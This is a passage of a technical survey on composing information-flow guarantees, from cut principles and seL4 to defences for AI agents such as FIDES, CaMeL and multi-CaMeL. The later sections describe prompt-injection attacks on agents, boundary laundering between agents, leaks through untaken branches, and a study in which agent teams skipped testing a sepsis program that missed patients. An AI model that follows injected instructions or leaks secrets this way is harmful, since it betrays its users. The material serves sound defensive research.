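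The **cut-blur principle** extends the limit to observers further away. Write *S*(*o*) for the source runs compatible with an observation *o*, and *S*(*k*) for those compatible with a run *k* on the cut. By the same splicing argument,

*S*(*o*) = the union of the sets *S*(*k*), over all *k* compatible with *o*.

For example, if someone on the internet sees nothing, the link may have carried nothing or *w*, so *S*(*o*) is the union of the two rows. A union of sets made of whole groups never splits a group, so the limit also holds on the internet, whatever the outer router does with the packets.

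A further theorem shows that the limit still holds if designers replace everything beyond the cut, as long as the same runs remain possible on the cut. Guttman and Rowe apply this to voting. A ballot box that hides which voter in a precinct cast which vote still does so when an election commission combines its results with those of other precincts. The two main theorems have been confirmed in the proof assistant PVS for executions whose events all occur in a single order.

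The cut must also block paths that run against the arrows, because messages in this model are synchronous and a receiver can affect a sender by refusing to take part. The designer must also prove the limit for the network as it is wired. The principle gives no false assurance about the encryption device that leaked when a wire carried its pad from *H*3 back to *H*2. The low line *L* alone separates the secret input *H*1 from the low user, but the added wire is not beyond that cut, so the theorem about later changes does not cover it. To put the wire beyond the cut, the designer would have to add *H*2 and *H*3 to the cut, and anyone who sees *H*2, *H*3 and *L* can calculate *H*1.

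Controlling the connections does not stop insiders from encoding secrets in permitted traffic. Guttman and Rowe assume that no program on the internal network hides private packets inside web requests, and they note that firewalls were not designed to prevent this.

### Interfaces that list forbidden flows

The cut principle needs someone who can analyse behaviour across the whole boundary. Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Flow Interfaces*, divide this work among the component designers. A component's **interface** contains three lists of forbidden flows between variables:

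- *Assumptions* are flows that the component's surroundings must not create.
- *Guarantees* are flows that the component itself must not create.
- *Properties* are flows that must not arise when the two are combined.

These resemble the assumptions and guarantees about shared variables described earlier, but they concern where information goes instead of who reads or writes a variable.

Bartocci and colleagues' main example is a car immobilizer, which prevents the engine from starting without the right transponder. The engine control unit sends the immobilizer a random number encrypted with a secret key, and the immobilizer must send back a suitable response encrypted with the same key. Both messages travel over the car's CAN bus, a shared network with no built-in security features, so the key itself must never reach the bus.

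The variables are *key*, the bus output *can*, a debugging output *deb*, and the messages *ecu* and *imm* from the control unit and the immobilizer. One draft interface has *key*, *ecu* and *imm* as inputs and *can* and *deb* as outputs. It guarantees that the component creates no flow from *key* to *can*, and assumes that the surroundings create none from *key* to *ecu* or *imm*. Its one property is that *key* never reaches *can*. Yet three permitted flows join into a forbidden path:

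| Flow | Created by | Why the interface permits it |
|---|---|---|
| *key* → *deb* | the component | the guarantee mentions only *can* |
| *deb* → *ecu* | the surroundings | the assumptions mention only flows from *key* |
| *ecu* → *can* | the component | nothing forbids it |

An automatic check finds such paths by alternating between flows permitted inside the component and flows permitted outside it. It does not join two consecutive flows inside the component, because the guarantee may permit each flow but not both together. For example, it permits *key* → *deb* and *deb* → *can* separately, but a component with both would also have the flow *key* → *can*, which is forbidden.

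The designer can block the path by assuming that *deb* never flows to *ecu* or *imm*, or by guaranteeing that *key* never flows to *deb*. The guarantee is better here because the requirement for the whole car also does not allow the key to reach the debugging port.

The same check helps divide the work between teams. In the paper's design, outside suppliers provide the key storage and the bus, and a team builds the control unit and the immobilizer. At first, the team's interface only assumes that the key does not reach the bus by another route. That assumption conflicts with the bus's interface, because the key could still reach the bus through *ecu* or *imm*. The team therefore guarantees that the key does not flow to either one, and two groups can then build the devices separately.

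*Information-flow interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds a bus that carries distance warnings to the brakes and wheel data to the odometer. Wheel data must not affect the brakes. Even if the bus keeps wheel data and warnings apart, wheel data could enter a distance warner outside the bus and reach the brakes as part of a warning. The bus's designer must assume that this does not happen, and the sending devices must guarantee it. An interface can also change with the state of the system. If only one device may use the bus at a time, the designer needs no assumption while the wheel sensor is using it.

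How much the check proves depends on what counts as a flow, which the theory leaves undefined by design. If flows are defined by the weaker version of GNI, for example, then in the encryption device neither *H*1 nor *H*2 flows to *L*, and *H*1 does not flow to *H*3. Adding the wire from *H*3 to *H*2 therefore creates no path from *H*1 to *L*, and the device passes the check even though *L* now equals *H*1, which is the kind of composition failure the check is meant to prevent.

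A safer rule counts a flow whenever a component uses one value to calculate another. This rule rejects the encryption device even when no connection makes it unsafe. Applied strictly, it also rejects the immobilizer, because an encrypted message depends on the key. The car's designers therefore have to treat encryption as stopping the flow and justify this with a separate cryptographic argument.

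### Separation kernels and seL4

A correct analysis of a wiring diagram is of little use if the real system has connections the diagram omits. On a single computer, a **separation kernel** can enforce the diagram. This small operating-system core divides the machine into partitions and lets them communicate only through channels listed in its configuration. John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981.

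The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4. *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification* (2013), a set of slides from NICTA, the Australian research institute that developed seL4, shows a system with partitions called Internet, Malware Filter, Audit and Work. Suppose downloads may go from Internet to the filter and from the filter to Work, but not directly from Internet to Work. Ordinary noninterference is too strict because Internet is supposed to affect Work. The appropriate condition is **intransitive noninterference**, which allows Internet to affect Work only through the filter. If there is no other route, the filter's output is a cut, and any limit proved there also holds for Work.

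*seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, gives a machine-checked proof of information-flow security that covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Earlier proofs of this kind for operating-system kernels did not cover the implementation. The proof builds on one by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) that the C code always follows its specification. That earlier proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. A later overview by Klein, Andronick and colleagues includes a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted for that code. The overview also describes a tool that automatically sets up the programs running on the kernel.

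The information-flow proof does not cover timing, so a partition might still signal to another by slowing down hardware they share, such as a memory cache. The proof also does not cover kernel code running on several processors at once, for the reasons Zhao and colleagues gave.

The kernel also leaves the contents of the partitions to the designer. If the malware filter is faulty, the kernel will deliver whatever the filter lets through. If an integrator puts McCullough's A and B in separate partitions and configures links in both directions, the kernel will carry their messages and the composite will leak as before. The kernel ensures the system has only the intended channels, but someone still has to show that those channels are safe.

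### What the methods cost

The methods differ most in what an integrator must check again when something changes:

| Method | Main restriction | After someone adds a connection | After someone replaces a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | no loops | search the network for loops | check the new component for GNI |
| Delay components | messages in loops wait for low events | add a delay to any new loop | check the new component for GNI |
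| Cut principle | every path must cross the cut | look for routes round the cut, and check what can now happen on it | before the cut, prove the limit again; beyond it, check that the same runs remain possible on the cut |
| Interfaces | no forbidden path, even one that carries nothing in practice | check the combined flows again | check the new component against the old interface |
| Separation kernel | only configured channels | change the configuration and check the new channels | check any limit that relied on the old component |

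Searching a diagram for loops or paths is fast and much easier than proving that a component is restrictive. Getting a complete diagram is harder. Suppose one team adds a link from X to Y while another adds a link from Y to X. Each change is safe on its own, but together they create a loop. Freedom from loops is not composable either, so someone has to check the whole network after both changes.

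Interfaces reduce this work most when components change often but their connections do not. A team can replace the immobilizer without consulting the team that builds the control unit, as long as the new version keeps the old guarantees and needs no new assumptions. If it needs a new assumption, for example that *deb* never flows to *imm*, the designers of the surrounding components have to confirm that they can meet it.

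## Information-flow guarantees in systems of AI agents

The methods for controlling connections assume that an engineer knows the connections in advance. But an AI agent, a language model with access to tools such as an email account or a database, makes many of its connections during a task, when it chooses which tool to call and what to send it. It may also read text written by strangers. In a **prompt injection** attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

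Training a model to ignore such instructions lowers the risk but provides no guarantee. Several research groups have therefore applied information-flow control to the ordinary code around the model.

### Labels on everything the model reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data a label with two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part marks it as trusted or untrusted. When the model writes something new, code outside the model labels the output by combining the labels of everything in the model's context. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. This rule may be stricter than necessary, because the summary may have used only one of the documents, but it is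 still difficult to trace precisely which inputs influenced a language model's output.

Before each tool call, the code compares the labels with a policy. Two rules cover most cases:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule is a form of noninterference that protects integrity instead of secrecy, with untrusted data as the high inputs and consequential actions as the low outputs.

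Applied naively, the rules would stop most useful work, because everything the model does after reading a stranger's email counts as untrusted. The two best-known designs, FIDES and CaMeL, avoid this with Simon Willison's *dual-LLM pattern*. Code stores untrusted text in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. A second, quarantined model can read the text but cannot call tools. If a user asks the system to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager, the main model can arrange both steps without reading any email.

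### FIDES

FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, hides a tool's result in a variable only when showing it would make the main model's label more restrictive. The main model can still read the variable, but its label then becomes more restrictive. It can also query the quarantined model about the variable and limit the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an action because it carries at most one bit.

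That limit applies to each answer separately. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label does not record how many answers the agent has used. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in a million. A designer who relies on this exception needs to keep a running total, as a privacy filter does. Costa and colleagues did not use constrained answers in their experiments.

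The confidentiality property they state is **explicit secrecy**, which is weaker than noninterference. Let *g* be the effect that one particular sequence of steps has on the data stored by the tools. Explicit secrecy requires, for every *g* the agent can produce and all stores *d*₁ and *d*₂,

if *d*₁ and *d*₂ agree on public data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) agree on public data.

Explicit secrecy compares two stores under the same steps, so it does not cover what an observer can learn from which steps the agent took. Suppose an agent reads a secret bit, then opens one public web page if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy because each sequence of steps has the same public effect whatever the secret is, but anyone who can see which page it opened learns the bit.

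The reasoning for the property is that, within a fixed sequence of steps, a secret can reach public data only through arguments and results, and the labels track both. This reasoning treats the language model as a deterministic function. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would effectively forbid any tool call that may write public data after a call that may have read a secret.

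They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model and no policy, a basic agent fell for 152 injections. With policies switched on, none succeeded, even against a basic agent that tracked labels but hid nothing. The main benefit of hiding data was in completed tasks:

| Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
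|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with labels and policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers part of the drop in completed tasks that the policy causes, except in travel, where the policy blocks little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some failures are intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids.

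### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL. CaMeL's main model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete Python program before any tool runs. An interpreter executes the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the main guarantee **control-flow integrity**, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The model that writes the plan never sees what the tools return, so hostile text cannot add a step, but it can still influence which of the planned branches the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that this *branch steering* remains a problem for agents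 that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where an attacker can disguise what appears. Their version of the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on the OSWorld benchmark.

CaMeL's tracking of secrets has no proof behind it, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps. The first is a classic problem from the 1970s. Take a secret bit *s* and two public variables, *t* and *r*, which both start at 1. The program sets *t* to 0 if *s* = 1, then sets *r* to 0 if *t* = 1. CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter only if the program actually carries out the assignment:

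| Secret *s* | *t* after the first test | Label of *t* | *r* after the second test | Label of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | public | 0 | public |
| 1 | 0 | secret | 1 | public |

In both runs, *r* equals the secret but has a public label. The interpreter follows only one run at a time, and the secret leaks through the assignment that the run skips.

The second gap is a failure of composition inside a single agent. When a run fails, code outside the interpreter starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. Most information-flow systems allow one such bit per run, but the interpreter does not track the outer code, which can repeat the leak until the whole secret is out. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that secrets can escape through timing and the number of times a loop runs.

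Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, trying each of the 16 tasks three times. It succeeded in 32 of 48 attempts without its policy checks and 18 of 48 with them.

Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof. The theorem concerns any two starting points that look the same to an observer. Let μ and ν give the probabilities of each visible outcome from the two starting points, with any missing probability standing for runs that never finish. There must then be a single ω, with total probability at most 1, such that

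μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every outcome.

If both always finish, μ and ν are equal. Otherwise they differ by at most the average probability of not finishing. Unlike explicit secrecy, the theorem rules out the agent that reveals a bit by its choice of web page. It holds for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by the model. It therefore covers several agents inside one LLMbda program, but it assumes that all data sources are part of the program.

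An agent written in LLMbda, using GPT-5.2 with its checks always on, completed 36 of 48 attempts at banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator that takes the user's request, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends messages. The user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The researchers had planted a hostile instruction in the database.

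1. The database agent returned the records. Its main model never saw them, so its plan did not change.
2. The orchestrator's program summarised the records and put the result into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent. Its main model did not see them either.
3. The messaging agent treated the sentence as a request from its user. Its main model read the hostile instruction and added a message to an outsider.

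Each agent kept to a plan based on what it trusted, but the system as a whole did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure **boundary laundering** because untrusted text becomes trusted when one agent passes it to the next.

This case differs from McCullough's example, in which A and B satisfied GNI for every sequence of inputs. CaMeL's guarantee depends on the assumption that the agent's instructions come from a trusted source, and the connection breaks that assumption. The encryption device failed in a similar way when a wire let its input depend on its own pad.

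Peters-Gill and colleagues consider agents arranged in a tree, where each parent calls its children as tools. They assume that a user can ask an agent to call any of its tools and either return the result or pass it to a second call. They prove that any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, a user can ask the agent to pass the tool's output to the child as an instruction. If the agent has a parent, a user can ask the parent to call the agent twice and use its first answer as the instruction for the second call.

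FIDES has the same weakness. Its final answer carries a label, which a receiving system could preserve. But FIDES labels user messages as trusted and public by default, so if a second FIDES agent receives the first one's answer as a plain user message, the original label is lost.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, **multi-CaMeL**, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter ensures that the instruction does not depend on any tool's output and that variables keep their labels when they pass to another agent. The child agent's main model receives only the instruction, so its plan depends only on trusted text. Inserting each child's plan into its parent's therefore gives one plan for the whole system, fixed by the user's request.

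To measure the difference, they divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration:

| Successful attacks (%) | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
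| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the attacks that succeed in the first column fail once each agent has its own protection, so those successes mainly reflect failures of single agents. The middle column shows the failures due to composition, where about nine of 4,745 attacks still succeeded, all through boundary laundering. Such successes were rare, but the benchmark's attacks were written for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the boundary.

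On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

These experiments used no data policies, so they tested whether attackers could take control of the agents but did not test whether secrets stayed secret. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the untaken-branch gap, which could let an instruction depend on a tool's output without the interpreter detecting it. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend the guarantee to agents that communicate as equals, share memory or exchange messages in loops.

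*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design that lets a subagent use tools after it has read untrusted data, but uses labels to restrict what it can then do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes GAAP, which keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, and SafeFlow, which passes risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages and agents. SafeFlow uses a model to assign the labels, so its checks can be no more reliable than those labels.

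### Labels that only go up

Keeping labels on every message creates the opposite problem, because the policy may then block harmless work. An agent with a memory takes on the strictest label it has received and passes it on to every agent it informs, so every agent that the sensitive data reaches ends up with the stricter label. The corrections between A and B continued forever, but with two labels this process ends even in a loop, because each agent's label can change only once.

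Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this *label creep* without language models. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share was about 5 percentage points higher in a star, where everything passes through a central agent, than in a network with direct links wherever the task needed them. In a ring, it was about 3 points higher than in that network. Across nine layouts, the share almost always fell as the density of links rose (a rank correlation of −0.96).

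Using more agents also helped, because each has a separate memory. So did giving the sensitive tools to a few agents. However, adding agents creates more links to monitor. Connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. The label still spread even with ideal links, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that real systems need a safe way to lower labels.

The simulation assumes that an agent takes on the label of everything it forwards. A multi-CaMeL orchestrator can forward a variable without its main model reading it, which should reduce the problem for tasks that don't require a decision based on the variable's contents.

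Existing designs give the power to relax a label to different parties:

| Design | Who can relax a restriction | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | the author of the policy | exceptions for answers with few possible values, or for calls made in a trusted context |
| Prudentia, a successor to FIDES | the user, who can mark untrusted data as trusted | no general power to make secret data public |
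| LLMbda | the plan, which can mark untrusted data as trusted | the proof of secrecy still holds |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which is designed to ask the user for fewer approvals. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With no human available, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It has no similar option for secrets. The user approves each disclosure separately, because whether it is appropriate depends on the situation. Choosing when one approval is enough is harder with several agents. If an approved email keeps its trusted label when it moves to another agent, that approval may permit actions the user never had in mind.

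### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

Labels can also miss secrets that no single piece of data contains. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several agents a different table. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might match them to purchases, and a third might match products to health conditions in insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three agents can work out that a named customer is probably monitoring a heart problem.

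The scenarios were designed so that no agent has enough information to reveal the secret alone, so every leak comes from combining answers from different agents. The attacker, run by the model Qwen3-32B, was given a correct plan for which questions to ask. The results therefore estimate the worst case, not how often an attacker would find such a plan unaided. The 119 scenarios included harmless questions that also required combining answers, to test whether a defence refused everything.

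Each cell gives the percentage of secrets fully protected, then the percentage of harmless questions answered:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Plus a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Plus an estimate of what the questioner already knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
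| One agent votes several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| All agents share histories and vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With reasoning alone, Qwen revealed at least part of the secret in 68.9% of sensitive cases and answered 68.9% of harmless questions, so it did not distinguish between the two. Gemini showed the same pattern.

Patil and colleagues favour shared voting, in which any agent can block an answer. Shared voting had the best average of the two percentages for Gemini, but repeated voting by one agent did slightly better for Qwen, as did a list with past questions for GPT-5. A stricter test pairs each secret with a harmless question and requires the right response to both. No defence passed this test more than 61.8% of the time.

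Every defence except plain reasoning relies on a list of sensitive combinations that someone has to write beforehand. A combination that nobody listed, or one that includes a table held by an outside organisation, could still get past them, as the two hospitals' records did. Differential privacy needs no list, but the noise it adds would make answers about a particular customer's order unreliable.

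In systems where a coordinator directs other agents, *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found sensitive data in the messages between agents in 68.8% of cases and in the final outputs in 27.2%. Checking only the outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations. These figures do not isolate leaks caused by connecting the agents, because an agent that sends another agent more than the recipient needs has already leaked by itself. The harm from internal messages depends on who can read them, such as an administrator with access to the logs or an attacker who controls one of the agents.

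## Does certifying each AI boundary certify the whole?

McCullough's counterexample suggests an argument about AI systems that evaluators certify one at a time. A **component certificate** is evidence that one system, examined alone, satisfies a stated property. The argument is:

1. Each AI system in a deployment has a certificate for some secrecy property.
2. That property is not composable.
3. The deployed systems exchange messages in loops, or contain one another.
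4. The certificates therefore do not establish the property for the whole deployment.

Even if every part passes certification, the whole is not guaranteed to be secure, though it may be. Some GNI systems still satisfy GNI when connected in a loop, and an integrator who knows more than the certificates contain may be able to prove that a particular deployment is safe. Whether anyone can claim that every part passed depends on what real certificates cover.

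### What current audits examine

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* explains, the provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements either by checking it internally or by involving an outside assessor, called a notified body. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By that update, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how a company manages quality. Many AI agents may never need an assessment, because most count as AI systems under the Act but, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, are not necessarily high-risk.

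It is also unclear what counts as one system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that delegates to three sub-agents, which retrieve documents, write code and draft emails. The same software and connections could count as one system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents are internal parts or separate products. If it is one system, the assessment covers the connected whole and the argument does not apply inside it. If it is four, each could pass its own assessment without showing that the combination is secure.

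Two provisions of the Act do cover connected systems. *Annex IV* requires providers to document how a system interacts with AI systems outside it, and *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems. But Nannini and colleagues found no guidance in any instrument on how to combine risk assessments along a chain of agents from different providers. They add that both routes to conformity assume an assessment at a single point in time, whereas an agent may choose its sub-agents later, while running.

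Illinois will require audits of AI developers instead of AI systems. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), large developers of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law's requirements. These include publishing and following a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

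Neither scheme certifies that a system satisfies GNI. The argument therefore applies most directly to certificates vendors might offer in the future, and to the proofs researchers already give for the code around some agents.

### What a passed test supports

Evaluators usually test an AI model's behaviour because they cannot prove theorems about it. Tests can neither establish GNI nor, by Clarkson and Schneider's result, refute it, because it depends on all the runs a system could perform. They are better suited to other properties:

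| Certified property | Can tests show a violation? | Can tests establish it? | Does it survive connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run obeys a rule, such as never emailing an unapproved address | yes | no | yes |
| GNI | no | no | not always |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate on a stated kind of input | yes, with some chance of error | yes, with some chance of error | only if the connection does not change the inputs |

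A rule about single runs of a system still holds when systems are connected, but it does not guarantee secrecy, because an approved recipient may learn something they should not.

The last row describes most AI evaluations. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL, so the limit for each model is about 0.3%. This limit applies only to attacks of the same kinds, in the same proportions.

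Connecting the agent to another can change those proportions. Suppose an agent reveals a password only when a message contains one particular phrase, which occurs in one test message in 100,000. A thousand tests will miss the flaw 99% of the time. If a second agent puts that phrase in every message it sends, the first will reveal the password every time. The second agent could still pass all its own tests, since the phrase itself is harmless.

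### The same model in a team

Two recent studies show how far a group's behaviour can differ from a single agent's. Neither measures secrecy, so they are evidence only about whether individual evaluations predict group behaviour.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, on the same programming tasks. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so they had to choose between safety and cost. In the other task, they built a news recommender and had to balance getting more views against spreading less misinformation.

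| Team's safety score minus the single agent's (percentage points) | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so even testing a team on one task may not predict how it will do on another. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but explained the recommender results less well.

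This differs somewhat from McCullough's kind of failure because the single-agent evaluation never covered the situation the coder faced in the team. The manager assigned the coder one module instead of the whole program, which gave it a different job from the agent working alone. The study used only Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up, and its goals were designed to conflict, so it does not show how often ordinary teams go wrong.

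*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator for all users of a shared resource with a team in which each user had a separate agent. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, the coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%. The team achieved 7% when its agents could not message each other.

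In a simulated clinic, messages had the opposite effect. The agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, and they already shared the calendar and patient notes. Letting Opus 5 agents message each other as well lowered their success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%. Both setups used the same model and differed only in how the agents were connected.

### Agents inside agents

Companies already deploy agents that direct other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ServiceNow's orchestrator, which coordinates specialised agents across departments. In such a system, a sub-agent replies to the orchestrator, which may then send it another request. Every branch is therefore a feedback loop between two components, even though a diagram of the system looks like a tree with no loops. Zakinthinos and Lee showed that feedback between two components is the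 only kind that can break GNI.

Nesting adds a problem that even a composable property does not solve. Suppose a company's orchestrator uses a records agent, which reads employees' medical files, and a booking agent, which reserves hotels and stores passport numbers. An employee who needs dialysis is about to travel.

1. The records agent tells the orchestrator that the traveller needs dialysis.
2. The orchestrator tells the booking agent to find a room next to a dialysis clinic.
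3. The booking agent sends this request to a hotel.

Each vendor has certified its agent with its own division into high and low events:

| Event | Records agent | Orchestrator | Booking agent | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical file arrives | high | – | – | high |
| "Traveller needs dialysis" | high | high | – | high |
| "Book a room next to the clinic" | – | high | **low** | high |
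| Passport number arrives | – | – | high | high |
| Request to the hotel | – | – | low | low |

No agent's low events depend on its own high inputs. The records agent has no low events, and the orchestrator shows outsiders only a fixed acknowledgement of each request. The booking agent's requests depend on its instructions but never on passport numbers. If all three agents accept input at any time, each satisfies forward correctability as well as GNI, yet the hotel still learns about the dialysis.

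The composition theorems do not apply because they assume that components agree on which shared events are visible. Mantel's lemma, for example, requires any event visible in a component's view to be visible in the view of the whole system, and the orchestrator's instruction breaks this rule. Making the two agents' labels agree exposes the leak, because one of the agents then fails certification. If both label the instruction high, the booking agent fails, because its request to the hotel depends on the instruction. If both label it low, the orchestrator fails, because the instruction depends on the medical file. But the vendor of a single agent cannot know which labels the whole system will need.

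Certifying the outer boundary does not show that the inner ones are secure either. Suppose the booking agent does not mention the clinic when it writes to the hotel. The system keeps the secret from the hotel, but travel staff who can read the booking agent's instructions still learn it.

### Boundaries as Markov blankets

Some writers on AI safety define boundaries by probabilities instead of labels. A **Markov blanket** is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once we know the blanket's values, knowing the inside gives us no more information about the outside. Andrew Critch uses an approximate version in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* to describe living systems, with AI containment as one intended application. Critch divides the world into a system's interior *V*, its environment *E*, and a boundary between them. The boundary has an active part *A*, through which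 the system acts, and a passive part *P*, through which it perceives.

Critch measures gaps in the boundary by conditional mutual information, which is the mutual information between two variables when we already know some others. Over one time step, the *exfiltration* is

*I*(*V**ₜ*; *P**ₜ*₊₁*E**ₜ*₊₁ | *A**ₜ**P**ₜ**E**ₜ*).

*Exfiltration* measures the information that leaves the interior without passing through *A*, and *infiltration* measures the information that enters without passing through *P*. The boundary is perfect when both are zero.

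A perfect boundary can still leak secrets. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, the password passes through *A*, so the exfiltration is zero. An evaluator can use the measure, much like a cut in Guttman and Rowe's theory, to decide where to look for leaks, but still has to check what passes through *A*.

The definition covers one system at a time, and perfect boundaries around two separate systems do not guarantee a perfect boundary around the pair. Suppose two agents hold copies of the same random bit, which exists nowhere else. The bit then leaks from the first agent into the environment without passing through that agent's *A*.

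| Boundary drawn around | Exfiltration |
|---|---|
| First agent | 0 bits |
| Second agent | 0 bits |
| Both agents | 1 bit |

When we draw the boundary around the first agent, the second is part of the environment. The environment then already contains the bit, so the first agent's interior adds nothing new. The same is true when we draw the boundary around the second agent. We can see the leak only when we draw the boundary around both. Copies of one model that share a secret instruction are in this position. An experimenter could find the leak by changing one agent's copy of the secret at a time and checking whether the leaked bit changes.

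Checking what passes through each *A* separately is not enough either, because one agent might publish an encrypted message and the other might publish the one-time pad that decrypts it.

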